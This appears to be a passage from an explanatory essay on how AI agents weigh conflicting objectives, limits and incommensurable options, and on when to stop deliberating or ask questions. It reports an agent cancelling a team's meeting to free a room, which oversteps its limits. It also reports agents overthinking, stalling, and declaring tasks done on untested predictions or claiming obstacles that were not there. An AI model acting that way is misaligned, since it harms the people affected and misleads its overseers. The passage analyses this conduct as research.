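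Jones and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs with policies that varied in their fuel reserves and in how they weighted rescuing the sailor against returning to base. Some policies balanced the two goals reasonably well. But in some runs, the ship spotted the sailor and then turned back, violating a widely shared norm that finding someone creates a duty to rescue them. A policy that never abandoned a spotted sailor, and otherwise turned back a little early, did nearly as well on both measures.

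The rule seems to sacrifice little partly because Jones and colleagues designed the scenario so that the ship could always save a sailor it had spotted. If some rescues were hopeless, following the rule could lose the ship without saving anyone. A defender of weighted objectives could also add "abandons a spotted sailor" as an objective and weight it heavily. That might work, but only if the agent already knows that spotting someone changes what it owes them, which the original weights on rescuing and returning don't capture.

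In the second case, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the naval ship can reach only one in time. Ranking its duties doesn't help because all four conflicts involve the same duty, to stop pirates, so the ship needs another reason to prefer one merchant. Jones and colleagues compared three strategies over 1,000 runs: helping the nearest merchant, helping the one with the highest likely ransom, and helping the one where intervening would avoid the most ransom on average. The third strategy, which considers both the ransom and the chance of arriving before the pirates board, did best.

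That was almost bound to happen, because the researchers judged the strategies by how much ransom they avoided. The more useful lesson is that an agent may have to weigh outcomes even when a duty is involved. If the records move threatened four teams and the agent could keep only one online, it would have to compare how much each would lose.

In a variation, command informs the ship by memo that merchants of all sizes are now getting water cannons to help them fight off pirates. In the simulation, two of the merchants have them. A ship that ignores the memo may protect a merchant that could have defended itself and leave a defenceless one to the pirates. Jones and colleagues add that the same claim in a random social media post might deserve less trust.

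The researchers decided which choice was right in each case through their own analysis, without surveying anyone. They argue that the cases are simple enough that each fact's relevance is evident. That is plausible for the sailor, but less so for the pirates, since many people would care more about the danger to each crew than about the ransom. The simulations compared fixed strategies, so they don't show that an agent following the five steps would choose well.

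### Making a new option

In the last case, the ship has to stop a pirate attack just as it spots an unidentified object adrift. Its standing orders require it to inspect such objects, and it may never find this one again if it leaves. But staying would let the pirates succeed. An agent that ranked its duties would probably chase the pirates and lose the object.

The ship also carries an aerial drone, which it normally uses to track lifeboats. It sends the drone to mark the object with a beacon, goes after the pirates, and inspects the object later. Jones and colleagues didn't simulate this case, so the plan's chance of success is unknown. But if it works, the ship meets both duties and doesn't have to decide which matters more.

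Decision analysts give similar advice. Keeney's value-focused thinking uses objectives to create better options, ideally before anyone trades one objective against another. The agent with the records could ask why the fast transfer is so disruptive. If the other team can't read the records while they are moving, the agent could give that team a temporary copy for an extra $150 and an hour's work. This creates option E, which takes 11 hours, costs $1,150 and causes a 1-hour outage.

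E is legal, and at the company's ratings it is worth about $330 more than B. It also makes the choice less sensitive to the hardest question, which is how much the company minds the outage. With E available, C becomes the best option only when the outage's rating passes about 450 points, instead of 150, so the agent will still choose correctly even if the company is much less certain of that rating.

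Looking for new options takes time, and a clever one can be a way of evading a limit. In the ClashBench case, for example, one new option was to cancel a team's meeting to free the room. An agent should therefore check whether each new option would break any limit or affect anyone else. The temporary copy, for instance, might expose private records to people who have no right to see them.

### Weigh it or treat it as a limit

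When an agent discovers an objective, it can ask whether someone with the authority to accept a loss on that objective would do so for a gain that the task could realistically offer. If so, the agent should weigh the objective against its others. If not, or if the agent can't tell who has that authority, it should treat the objective as a limit until someone settles the matter.

| Discovery | Who can accept the loss | Treatment |
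|---|---|---|
| An outage of more than 4 hours | Nobody in the company | Limit |
| A shorter outage for a team in the company | A manager responsible for both teams | Weigh |
| A break in service promised to a customer | The customer | Limit, unless the customer agrees |

The test covers only realistic gains because almost any rule has an exception in an extreme case. Most people would accept a 5-hour outage to save a life, but moving records faster won't save one. The test also keeps the agent from treating a fine as the price of breaking the law, since its manager has no authority to waive it.

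The strongest objection is that limits stop making sense when results are uncertain. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) sets out three ways to apply an absolute rule to an action that might break it, and finds fault with all of them. Suppose B has a 3% chance of overrunning the 4-hour limit. If the agent may take no risk at all, it can't choose B, and it probably can't choose C either, because every action carries some risk. If the limit rules out only actions that are certain to breach it, it never applies, since even A might finish surprisingly early.

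The third way is to set a threshold, such as a 5% chance of a breach. B then passes. But if the agent makes two such moves, the chance of at least one breach is 5.9%, so the pair is impermissible even though each move is permissible on its own. Over 100 moves, the chance is about 95%. This matters more for an agent than for most people, because a company may run the same agent thousands of times.

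Treating a breach as infinitely bad doesn't help when every option risks one. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor choosing among three drugs that would all cure a patient but have a 20%, 1% or one-in-100-million chance of killing them. If the patient's death counts as an infinite loss, all three drugs have the same infinite expected loss, although the third is obviously best.

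Smith replies that strict priorities can work if we may ignore sufficiently small risks, and proposes judging whether a risk is small by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable. Philosophers still dispute this proposal, and an agent would need some way to measure abnormality. A company could more easily set one limit on the risk of a breach across all its moves. To keep the total below 5% over 100 moves, it would have to keep each one below about 0.05%, which rules out B at 3%. If the company finds that too expensive, it has to decide how much time and money to spend making a breach less likely. The agent still may not knowingly choose an illegal outage, but the company has to weigh the risk of causing one by accident.

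## Choosing when no single set of weights is right

The company may have no single correct rating for the outage. The agent with the records has assumed so far that one exists, even if the company can't easily state it, but a manager who knows all the facts might find both 60 and 180 points reasonable and have no grounds for preferring either. To see what the agent can do in that case, suppose that no law limits the outage and a temporary copy is impossible, so the choice is again among A, B and C.

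### Neither better nor equal

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. In a classic example, a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his elderly mother, and he found neither option better. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the choice would have stayed hard even if the student had known exactly how much good each option would do.

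To check that such options aren't simply equal, philosophers make a small improvement to one of them. Suppose the Free French offer the student a slightly more useful post. The argument then runs:

1. Joining is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Joining with the better post is better than joining without it.
3. Joining with the better post is still not better than staying.
4. So joining and staying are not equally good. If they were, anything better than joining would also be better than staying.

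The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that "incommensurable" has several meanings. Some writers use it for values that have no common unit, but such values can still be comparable. No unit measures both a lifetime's achievement and a slice of apple pie, yet the achievement obviously contributes more to a good life. So an agent can't conclude that a choice is hard just because time, money and goodwill are different kinds of thing.

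### Why such choices are hard

The simplest explanation is that one option is better but we don't know which. This would also explain the test result, because someone who can't tell whether joining is much better or much worse than staying will still be unsure after one option improves slightly.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) gives two arguments against this explanation. The first is that people have authority over some questions, such as which dessert tastes better to them right now. You might be unable to rank lemon sorbet against apple pie, then add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it for you, and still not find it tastier than the sorbet. There is no further fact about your taste to discover. The second is that we only need enough confidence for the decision at hand. You can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights to carry on to work, but you would want to be surer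 that you hadn't left a baby in the car. Similarly, you can be sure enough that neither of two careers is better and that they aren't equal.

The dessert argument works well for tastes but is weaker for the records, because the manager has no special authority on how much an outage would hurt another team. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field think the student's choice is hard because of the values involved, while a minority attribute the difficulty to ignorance. The disagreement matters in practice for an agent. If the manager lacks a fact, finding it may settle the choice, but if B and C are incommensurable, the agent could collect facts indefinitely and get no closer to an answer.

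Chang's own explanation is that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. When one option is better, the difference in value has a size and a direction. When the options are equal, it has neither, and when they are on a par, it has a size but favors neither option. This can happen when options are close in overall value but very different in kind, such as a career in philosophy that offers intellectual excitement and a career in law that offers financial security. Chang acknowledges that "close in overall value" is imprecise. People may grasp it intuitively, but a program needs a way to determine whether two options are close enough.

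Hájek and Rabinowicz, in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, give an account that is easier to turn into a calculation. They compare options using all the rankings that a person could permissibly hold. B is better than C if every permissible ranking puts B first, and the two are incommensurable if some put B first and others put C first. They liken the rankings to jurors who disagree, except that the jury can be inside one person's head. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) argues that their account escapes a paradox about population size only by accepting serious drawbacks, but the records case requires only the basic idea.

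### Using a range of ratings

Keep the time swing at 100 points and the cost swing at 50, and call the outage swing s. The options then have these scores, before the agent divides by the total, which doesn't affect their order:

- A: 100
- B: 75 + 5s/6
- C: 50 + s

As before, B wins when s is from 30 to 150. A wins below that range and C above it.

Suppose the company would accept any rating from 40 to 140, which means paying between about $53 and $187 to prevent an hour of outage. B is the better option throughout that range, so the agent can go ahead with it without asking the manager for a precise weight.

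Now suppose the permissible range is 60 to 180, or $80 to $240 an hour. This rules out A, but B is ahead at the lower ratings and C at the higher ones. Shortening C from 40 hours to 37 adds 10 points to its score, which isn't enough to settle the choice:

| Outage swing | B | C in 40 hours | C in 37 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 125 | 110 | 120 |
| 90 | 150 | 140 | 150 |
| 150 | 200 | 200 | 210 |
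| 180 | 225 | 230 | 240 |

The faster version of C is better than the slower one at every rating, but B still beats the faster version whenever s is below 90. B and C therefore pass the small improvement test for incommensurable options. If C took less than 35.5 hours, the improvement would be large enough for C to beat B at every permissible rating.

A manager may find it easier to say which ratings are clearly too low or too high than to name the right one. The ends of the range will be rough, because nobody can explain why 180 is permissible and 181 is not. The agent can check whether moving the ends would change the result. In the first range, the result changes only if the lower end falls below 30 or the upper end rises above 150. Each end is only 10 points from that limit, so the agent should ask whether a rating below 30 or above 150 could also be reasonable.

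Hájek and Rabinowicz also allow for degrees, so that one option can come close to being better than another. In the second range, B beats the 40-hour C at three-quarters of the ratings, but this majority is a weak reason to choose B because the fraction depends on how the agent measures the range. If it uses minutes of outage per dollar instead of dollars per hour of outage, B is ahead in 90% of the same range.

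### Minimax regret

The agent can use minimax regret to choose between B and C without counting ratings. An option's regret at a given rating is how far it falls behind the best option at that rating. The agent finds each option's largest possible regret and chooses the option with the smallest one.

| Option | Regret if s is 60 | Regret if s is 180 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 130 | 130 |
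| B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The rule picks B. Each point is worth $16 to the company, so B is at most $80 worse than the best option and C could be $240 worse.

The rule assumes that the worst case matters most, that both ends of the range deserve equal attention, and that a point of regret at one rating counts as much as a point at another. When only B and C remain, the rule is equivalent to using the midpoint of the range, 120, so the choice again depends on a single weight that nobody had to defend. A small improvement can also change the choice. If C takes 37 hours, its largest regret falls to 5 and B's rises to 15, so the rule switches to C, although the company still has no preference.

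The choice can also be arbitrary because it depends on the range and the unit of regret. If someone raises the top of the range above 240 for no particular reason, the rule picks the 40-hour C instead of B. With a range of 60 to 300, the largest regret in dollars is $400 for B and $240 for C, so the rule picks C. If regret is instead measured in hours of outage at each rating's own price, the largest is one hour for B and three for C, so the rule picks B.

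An option the agent won't choose can still change the result. Suppose C takes 37 hours, so the rule favors it over B. The agent then finds another plan that takes 10 hours, costs $880 and causes a 6-hour outage. The new plan has a largest regret of 42.5 points, so the rule rejects it. But it does well at low ratings, which raises C's largest regret from 5 to 17.5. B's stays at 15, so the rule now favors B.

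Minimax regret makes most sense when a correct rating exists but the company doesn't know it, because the rule then limits a real loss. If no rating is correct, the company will never discover that it lost $240, and the rule is only a repeatable way to pick an option. That may be good enough when the stakes are low, there are reasons for where the range starts and ends, and the agent reports which rule it used.

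### Why an optimiser can't tell

The agent noticed that B and C were incommensurable only because it considered a range of ratings. Wang argues that current AI agents can't notice this at all, because they are designed to optimise. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent with several objectives either combines them into one score or lists all the options that no other option dominates.
2. A single score always puts one option ahead or makes the two equal, so it leaves no room for a third possibility.
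3. A list of undominated options doesn't supply the missing distinction. It can contain incommensurable options, equal options, and options of which one is plainly better.
4. No later step in the process recovers the distinction, so the agent never finds out that a choice is hard.

*Why Not Subagents?* illustrates the second step with pizza toppings. Someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant an equal score, all three toppings would have the same score, which contradicts the person's preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

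For the third step, Wang imagines a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other, because each is better in one respect, but nobody would find the choice hard. Listing the undominated options is still useful for ruling out bad ones. For example, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donor livers, discarded the dominated rules, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

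Measuring how undecided a system is also doesn't show why it is undecided. A model that gives B and C a 50% chance each may rate them equal, lack a fact, or face a hard choice.

Wang says this creates three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. The first is blockage. If people's values don't fix an exact exchange rate between, say, efficiency and fairness, a system that needs one can't represent those values. This would be true even if all ethicists agreed, because they might agree that several rates are permissible.

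The second is untrustworthiness. If Sartre's student had found the choice easy, we might have wondered about his character. Similarly, we may hesitate to delegate serious decisions to an agent that never finds anything hard.

The third is unreliability, which affects systems that learn values from people's choices. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it only after some thought. The choice looks the same in each case. An agent that studied the company's past projects could likewise mistake an arbitrary decision for evidence of how much weight the company gives to avoiding outages.

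Blockage and unreliability are more serious than untrustworthiness, because they can make an agent choose a trade-off that matches nobody's priorities. Untrustworthiness depends on how people feel about the agent, and they might feel differently if it made good choices. Wang also concedes that older software can't identify hard choices either and that we have lived with it, but AI agents do more general work with less supervision.

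### A panel that must agree

Wang's proposed remedy builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury. The agent would contain several reward models, each scoring options with slightly different weights. If all of them score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options equally, the agent is indifferent between them. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard.

In the records case, two models are enough, one with s at 60 and the other at 180, because any option that beats another at both values also beats it at every value in between. Both models rank A below B, but they rank B and C differently, and still do when C takes 37 hours. Wang hasn't built such a panel and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Someone would also have to choose the panel's models, and if s had been 60 and 140, both models would have ranked B above the 40-hour C.

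Wang distinguishes the panel from robust optimisation, which looks for a choice that remains acceptable across a range of weights. Robust optimisation assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown, whereas the panel assumes that no single set is correct. An agent could run the same calculation for both, but it should respond differently to a disagreement, because searching for the correct weights makes sense only if they exist.

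A panel can give strange advice about gambles, preferring a coin toss to a certain option even when it prefers neither result of the toss to that option. Suppose the company could also finish in 33 hours for $400 with a one-hour outage, a compromise almost exactly halfway between B and C but half an hour slower than the midpoint. The panel prefers neither B nor C to this compromise. But a coin toss between B and C has a higher average score than the compromise at every permissible rating, so the panel unanimously prefers the toss.

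*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that a person whose preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes can't both avoid such gambles and follow the independence axiom, a standard rule for comparing gambles. The paper suggests giving up the axiom. An agent could more simply refuse to introduce a gamble when it has an acceptable option without one, but that won't help when every option is risky.

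### Whether language models choose at all

Wang's main examples are self-driving cars and organ allocation, because Wang thinks language models don't really make choices. On this view, a model that recommends Lisbon is predicting what a person in that role would write, and has no objective of its own to eat good seafood or save money. Wang extends this to agents that act through tools, since they work the same way underneath.

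Wang's claim is hard to accept when applied to the agents in ClashBench. One of them cancelled a team's meeting to free a room, and it could have done otherwise. Whether or not it weighed anything internally, the team lost its meeting, and the agent's developer needs a way to describe and correct what it did. Wang also acknowledges that if the claim is right and language models don't optimise over real options, the argument about optimisers may not apply to them directly. That argument applies most clearly to an agent that uses an additive value model with one set of weights.

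Even if we judge language models by their behavior, Wang says, no study has shown that they can tell incommensurable options from equal ones. Most studies assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Researchers could use the small improvement test, asking a model to compare B with C and then with the faster version of C. If the model doesn't rank B against either version, but prefers the faster C to the original, it isn't treating B and C as equal. It might still be merely uncertain, so Wang doubts that behavior alone could ever identify incommensurability.

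### Paying to go round in a circle

An agent that may choose either B or C could waste money by switching between them. Suppose it has reserved a slot for B, cancels it to follow C, then returns to B and pays a $50 rebooking fee. Each switch is permissible, but the agent now has B for $650 when it could have kept B for $600. Some permissible ratings support the first switch and others support the second, but no single rating supports both.

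A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew all the offers in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that a rational person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. This would rule out incommensurable options.

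The agent could have escaped the rebooking fee by staying with C. It could also have been cautious and never left B, because leaving offered nothing it preferred to B and risked a higher bill. Gustafsson's stronger pump turns this caution against it. Here is a version for the records. The agent has B for $600 and knows that it will receive four offers, each of which it sees only if it refuses the one before:

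1. Pay an extra $50 and keep B.
2. Pay an extra $100 and keep B.
3. Switch to C.
4. Switch to C with a $50 surcharge, or keep B for free.

The agent reasons backward from the fourth offer, where it might choose either B or C with a surcharge, since the two are incommensurable. At the third offer it would therefore take C without the surcharge, to avoid the risk of getting C with it. At the second it might pay $100 for B or go on to get C. At the first it therefore pays $50, to avoid the risk of paying $100, even though it could have kept B for free by refusing every offer. Nobody is likely to make these offers, but Gustafsson argues that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which offers they happen to meet.

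*There are no coherence theorems* replies that the agent can protect itself with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up B at $600, it won't take B at $650. In the longer series, an agent that has refused C at the third offer won't accept C with a surcharge at the fourth, so it keeps B. Because it can foresee this, it has no reason to pay at the start. The essay also shows that the policy never makes the agent act against a preference, as long as its preferences are consistent, it knows the offers in advance and it can plan ahead.

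Gustafsson considers a similar policy and rejects it. By the fourth offer, C without the surcharge is gone, and regretting it is like worrying about a sunk cost, so having refused it shouldn't make it irrational to take C with the surcharge now. This is a fair objection to the claim that rationality requires the policy. But a developer can adopt the policy without showing that, because it is permissible, prevents waste and needs only a log of the options the agent has turned down.

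The policy needs a change before an agent can use it mid-task. The agent turned down B in favor of A before it discovered the outage. Suppose B's price has since risen to $650. B is now worse than when the agent refused it, so the policy, read literally, forbids choosing it. The agent would continue with A and cut the other team off for 12 hours, even though B at $650 beats A at every permissible rating. The proof doesn't cover this case because the agent didn't know what was coming.

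*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers a safer rule, adapted from one that *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) proposed for people with incomplete preferences. The agent first discards any plan that is worse than another available plan. It consults its past only to break ties among the plans that remain. The agent with the records would therefore take B at $650 over A but still refuse to go from B to C and back for a fee.

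Such a rule could gradually give the agent preferences it didn't start with. Once it has left B for C, it refuses the more expensive version of B, just as if it preferred C. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that this process has a limit, even if unforeseen options keep appearing, and that some choices always stay open. In a comment on the paper, a reader objects that when the agent can foresee its options, the rule merely moves the narrowing to the start. Sticking to one plan for this move is fine for the company. It would be worse if the agent treated its own arbitrary choice as company policy and applied it to the next move.

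### Committing to a value

A company can adopt a policy by deciding what it wants to stand for. Chang thinks people can resolve hard choices this way. When their existing reasons don't favor either option, they can commit to something about one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to intellectual excitement may then have most reason to become a philosopher, while someone who commits to financial security may have most reason to become a lawyer. People can also drift into law because it is the easiest path or pleases their parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, but people who drift haven't made the reason their own.

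The manager could commit the company to not making other teams pay for its savings. C would then be the right choice, even though no fact about the outage has changed. Chang allows people to undo a commitment as soon as they can no longer stand behind it, so a commitment alone doesn't prevent money pumps, and the agent still needs its log.

Wang doubts that an agent could make such a commitment. Resolving a hard choice, in Wang's sense, means coming to prefer one option through deliberation that changes what one wants. An agent can toss a coin, or drop the panel and use one set of weights, but then it has only picked an option without resolving the choice. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only within limits that people designed for their own purposes. Wang distinguishes this from upbringing, which also shapes people's values, on the grounds that people don't usually revise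 their aims to serve the purposes of a higher authority.

Even if agents could resolve hard choices, it might be unwise to let them. An agent that can revise its objectives may move away from its principal's objectives, and its decisions become harder to explain. Perhaps people should also make some trade-offs themselves, however capable the agent is. But Wang points to choices where no person can respond in time and a random pick seems inappropriate. If we ever hold agents accountable for their choices, they may also need to be able to resolve the hard ones, though Wang calls this a big "if".

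Chang would leave the commitment to people. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts our values, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. She says AI should learn to recognise hard choices and present them to us. Wang replies that this would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which may face many hard choices on one trip and can't hand each one to the driver.

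They disagree less if we separate making a commitment from applying it. The company can decide in advance that sparing other teams comes first whenever the permissible ratings disagree, and the agent can apply that decision immediately. If nobody has made a commitment, the agent can still pick B or C, as long as it says that it picked and doesn't treat the pick as a precedent.

One person's commitment can't settle a disagreement between two people. Suppose the range of 60 to 180 exists only because the manager says 60 and the head of the other team says 180. Each has a definite view, so neither faces a hard choice. The decision belongs to someone responsible for both teams.

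Who decides matters more when the same choice comes up many times. If a thousand copies of the agent face it and all use minimax regret, they all pick B, and other teams lose 2,000 hours that C would have spared them. Each pick is permissible, but together they create a policy that nobody with authority chose, one that favors the company's time over other people's.

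## When to stop deliberating, ask or act

The agent with the records could ask its manager for an exact outage rating instead of working with a range of 60 to 180 points. Before asking, it should estimate the value of that information. The agent can avoid paralysis by thinking further or asking a question only while the expected improvement in its choice outweighs the time and effort required. Dennis Lindley and Ronald Howard worked out much of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s.

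### What an exact rating is worth

Suppose a correct rating exists and is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 180. The average is 120, which gives A 100 points, B 175 and C 170. If the agent doesn't ask, it should choose B.

The answer would change that choice only if the rating turned out to be above 150, where C overtakes B. With s as the rating, C's lead over B is

(50 + s) − (75 + 5s/6) = s/6 − 25

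This lead grows from 0 points at 150 to 5 points at 180, so it averages 2.5 points over that range. The chance that the rating falls in that range is 30/120, so learning the exact rating is worth 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 points.

Since 100 points stand for 30 hours, 0.625 points are worth about 11 minutes of completion time, or $10. If the agent has to stop work until the manager replies, asking is worthwhile only if the reply takes less than about 11 minutes. This limit is generous, because it assumes that the manager's time is free and that the manager knows the exact figure.

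A wide range doesn't by itself make the question worth asking. These three ranges are all 120 points wide, and B is the best option on average in each:

| Possible ratings | When the answer would change the choice | Value of an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 120 | Below 30, where A wins | 3.125 points, or $50 |
| 30 to 150 | Never | Nothing |
| 60 to 180 | Above 150, where C wins | 0.625 points, or $10 |

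With a range of 30 to 150, one manager might price an hour of outage at $40 and another at $200, and settling their dispute wouldn't change the choice. With either of the other ranges, the answer has a one-in-four chance of changing the choice. The answer is worth five times as much when the range starts at 0, because wrongly choosing B over A can lose 25 points, while wrongly choosing B over C loses at most 5.

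The agent can often ask a more useful question than how to weight the objectives. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody on the other team works at night. If so, the agent could run A overnight without disturbing anyone, and A would beat the planned B by 45 points on average. Finding out whether anyone works at night is therefore worth 4.5 points, or $72.

An answer is also worth more when the same choice recurs. An answer worth $10 hardly justifies interrupting a manager, but if a thousand copies of the agent face the same choice, one answer is worth $10,000. If B and C are incommensurable, the calculation doesn't apply, because there is no exact figure to learn.

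### Deciding how long to decide

That calculation took some effort. The agent could ask whether the effort was worthwhile, then whether asking that was worthwhile, and so on. An agent that had to justify all its thinking in advance would never start, because the justification also requires thinking.

One reply comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and knowledge look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. They set a standard, search until something meets it, and lower it if nothing does. Simon called this satisficing. The agent with the records might look for a move that takes under 30 hours, costs under $800 and causes less than 4 hours of outage. B qualifies, so the agent can start the move.

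Satisficing stops the regress because the agent doesn't have to estimate what further searching would bring. But someone has to set the standard, and taking the first option that meets it can be arbitrary. The agent can avoid most of this problem by applying the standard to its deliberation instead. It compares every option it knows about, then stops once it roughly estimates that further thought is worth less than, say, $20.

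Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied reasoning about how much to reason in the early 1990s and called it metareasoning. A common shortcut is to estimate the value of only the next step, which misses questions whose answers are useful only together. For example, learning that the other team doesn't work at night is no use unless the fast transfer service also runs at night, so an agent that values each question separately may ask neither.

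*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) argues that an agent should judge a task's difficulty before it starts reasoning. This would save effort on trivial tasks, but difficulty is a poor guide to how long to spend on a trade-off. Choosing between B and C is hard because they are almost equally good, so picking the worse one would make little difference.

### Agents that think instead of looking

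In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), Cuadron, Li and colleagues looked for paralysis in agents that repair software. They gave 19 models real bug reports from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and analysed about 3,900 attempts. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for how much the agent relied on its own reasoning when it should have acted and checked the results. The researchers didn't tell it which repairs had worked. Four experts also scored 20 attempts, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's.

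The study describes three patterns. In "analysis paralysis", an agent writes increasingly elaborate plans without carrying them out. In "rogue actions", it issues several actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In "premature disengagement", it gives up or declares the task finished because of a prediction it never tested. Only the first pattern involves delay. In the other two, the agent acts or stops too soon, so the score measures neglect of evidence more than slowness.

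Models trained for step-by-step reasoning had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. In both groups, models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs, perhaps because weaker models are prone to both overthinking and failure. OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of the bugs for $400 at low reasoning effort and 29.1% for $1,400 at high effort. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice at low effort and kept whichever attempt had the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3% for $800. Differences between models or bugs don't explain this improvement over a single low-effort run, because both attempts used the same model on the same bug. But the judge that scored the attempts may have picked up other signs of failure besides overthinking.

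o1 scored slightly higher for overthinking at low reasoning effort (2.8) than at high effort (2.4), so long reasoning wasn't the cause. A developer who simply caps an agent's thinking might therefore make it ignore evidence more often. Giving o1 a built-in way to call tools lowered its high-effort score to 1.05 and raised its success rate to 47.7%.

Other studies found models reasoning when they should have looked something up. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, found that DeepSeek-R1 was among the best at planning but got only 16% of one set of tool-use tasks right, apparently because it invented results. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly reasoned that an online document was unreachable, then returned a disclaimer without running a search.

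To test whether six open models reasoned for too long, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cut off 16 reasoning traces per question at different points. Later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged, and some later stretches lowered it. The test used benchmark questions with known answers, but an agent's choices may keep improving for longer if it learns new facts as it works.

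One agent can also think too much about one task and too little about another. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) built an agent from small models and used GPT-4.1 to judge its reasoning. When Phi-4-reasoning wrote the final answers, GPT-4.1 found too much reasoning on 89% of 500 mathematics problems and too little on 62% of 165 research tasks. But the researchers capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, and Phi-4-reasoning reached the cap almost every time, so the cap may explain some of the cases judged "too little". The leading models could behave quite differently.

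The best evidence from ordinary work is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. Some of the 17% must be technical faults, but stalling is clearly common enough for users to notice.

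### What questions buy

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) state the value-of-information rule for agents in *LHAW* and list three drawbacks of asking: interruption, delay and the user's loss of trust in an agent that asks too much. To measure the value of the missing information, they removed details from clear tasks to produce 285 incomplete versions. They ran agents on each version to see whether the gap caused failure, made results vary or did no harm. A simulated user could supply whatever was missing.

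On 100 tool-calling tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. When they asked, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.73 questions and Sonnet 1.11. Being able to ask raised each model's success rate by 32 percentage points, so GPT-5.2's extra questions had no apparent benefit.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet about the user. When told the user was waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When told the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, and progress rose by 16.7 points, which is about two-thirds of the benefit from fewer than half the questions. Whether the other 142 questions were worth asking depends on how valuable the executive's time is, and Pu and colleagues leave that calculation to later work. They also leave out conflicting instructions. In their tasks the user always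 knows the missing answer, while the company may have no ready answer about the outage.

### When an answer comes too late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of these task versions to measure how the value of an answer changes as work goes on. The researchers stopped the agents from asking and supplied the missing information themselves, in a message sent after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that a fully informed agent would take. The message might be "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." For comparison, they ran each task with full information from the start and with the information missing throughout. Four models attempted the tasks from one benchmark and three models attempted those from the other two, with three tries in each condition, for 6,048 runs in total.

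The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of the three tries succeeded. "Goal" means the agent didn't know what to produce, "input" means it didn't know where to find the data, and "constraint" means it was missing a rule or threshold.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
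| Input, tool tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Constraint, tool tasks | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, code repair | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, code repair | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, and by 70% the benefit was gone. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second one. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, but without further guidance the models produced JSON. A correction at 10% prevented the mistake. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong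 format.

In code repair, supplying a goal 90% of the way through the task still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. According to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but in these two benchmarks that is clearly true only for missing inputs in the tool tasks. The third benchmark, which simulates office work, was too hard to show whether late answers hurt. Agents succeeded in at most 29% of its cases even with full information, and timing made no reliable difference. The samples are also small, and the sharp drop for goals is based on 18 combinations of task and model.

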